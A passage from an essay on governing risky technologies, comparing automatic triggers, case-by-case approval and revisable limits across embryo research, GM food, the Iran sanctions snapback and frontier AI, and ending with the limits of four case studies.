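With an automatic trigger, the strict outcome takes effect unless people vote to prevent it, so delay no longer blocks it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had one. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China, which refused to recognize them. A trigger can therefore get around a deadlock, but it cannot make unwilling governments enforce the result.

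Triggers also need to rest on a fact that is hard to dispute. Embryologists can agree that 14 days have passed, but AI testers may disagree about whether a model can "greatly" speed up research, and a company that expects the trigger to fire has a strong incentive to argue about the test. OpenAI's partial pause over Astra shows how much discretion a developer has when it decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

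Regulators can also require fresh proof for each new system, so that approval of the last one isn't enough. The HFEA licenses embryo research project by project, and the applicant has to show that the work needs human embryos. For research beyond 14 days, HFEA members wanted applicants to justify the extra time and ask for no more than they needed. In the EU, each new variety of genetically modified food or feed needs its own approval, which expires after ten years.

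Requiring proof of safety each time addresses the worry that each small step will look safe because the last one was. Whether this tightens or loosens a limit depends on what it replaces. It would restrain a company that can now release any model it likes. In embryo research, the ISSCR loosened a limit by replacing a flat prohibition with review of individual proposals. Even a demanding reviewer will approve some proposals, and later applicants will cite those approvals.

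### When the line is in the wrong place

People who set a limit early know less than those who come after them. If the 14-day limit on embryo research was too short, it has slowed progress on miscarriage and birth defects, and patients have been harmed without knowing it. Supporters of the research can point to work done within the limit, which the HFEA credits with helping to raise the pregnancy rate per embryo transferred for younger IVF patients from 11 percent in 1991 to 42 percent in 2022. Europe's rules on gene-edited plants may have been a mistake of the same kind, and agreeing on a correction took more than seven years after the court ruling.

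So a limit needs some way to change, and it matters who has to be persuaded. The Nuffield review planned to hear from about 200 people in community discussions and to bring up to 110 others together for a citizens' summit, without asking either group to vote. Scientists could then make their case in public to people with no stake in the research. This is slow, but it makes the limit hard to change quietly. Legislators could also write down at the start what evidence would justify a change, before anyone knows who would benefit.

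How rigid a ban should be depends on whether lifting it too early would be worse than keeping it too long. Suppose that lifting a ban now carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, and that waiting ten years would remove the risk. Waiting is then the better choice if the disaster would be more than 20 times as bad as ten years without the benefits. Many people would say that human extinction caused by superintelligence is far worse than that. But those who expect AI to cure major diseases think a delay would do great harm, and someone who puts the risk at one in a million would favor waiting only if the disaster were more than a million times as bad as the delay. The calculation also assumes that we learn how to remove the risk while we wait, so a ban would need to be accompanied by safety research.

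### Four cases are not many

These four cases are weak evidence for any general theory because they were picked after their outcomes were known. They are well known partly because the limits lasted, at least for a while. The Hague ban on aerial bombing is much less famous, and other bans may have collapsed so quickly that hardly anyone remembers them. The cases also differ in too many ways to tell which feature made a limit last. Human cloning, for example, had an early ban, a distinct act to prohibit, good substitutes, determined opponents and almost no customers.

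Most importantly, none of these limits stood in the way of as much money as a limit on AI would. In the June debate, the fertility doctor Lord Winston complained that private clinics were changing hands for several hundred million pounds. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were together approaching $100 billion in annualized revenue, and their investors are paying for models that do not exist yet. Prohibition, which did face a large industry and millions of customers who missed the product, lasted less than 14 years.
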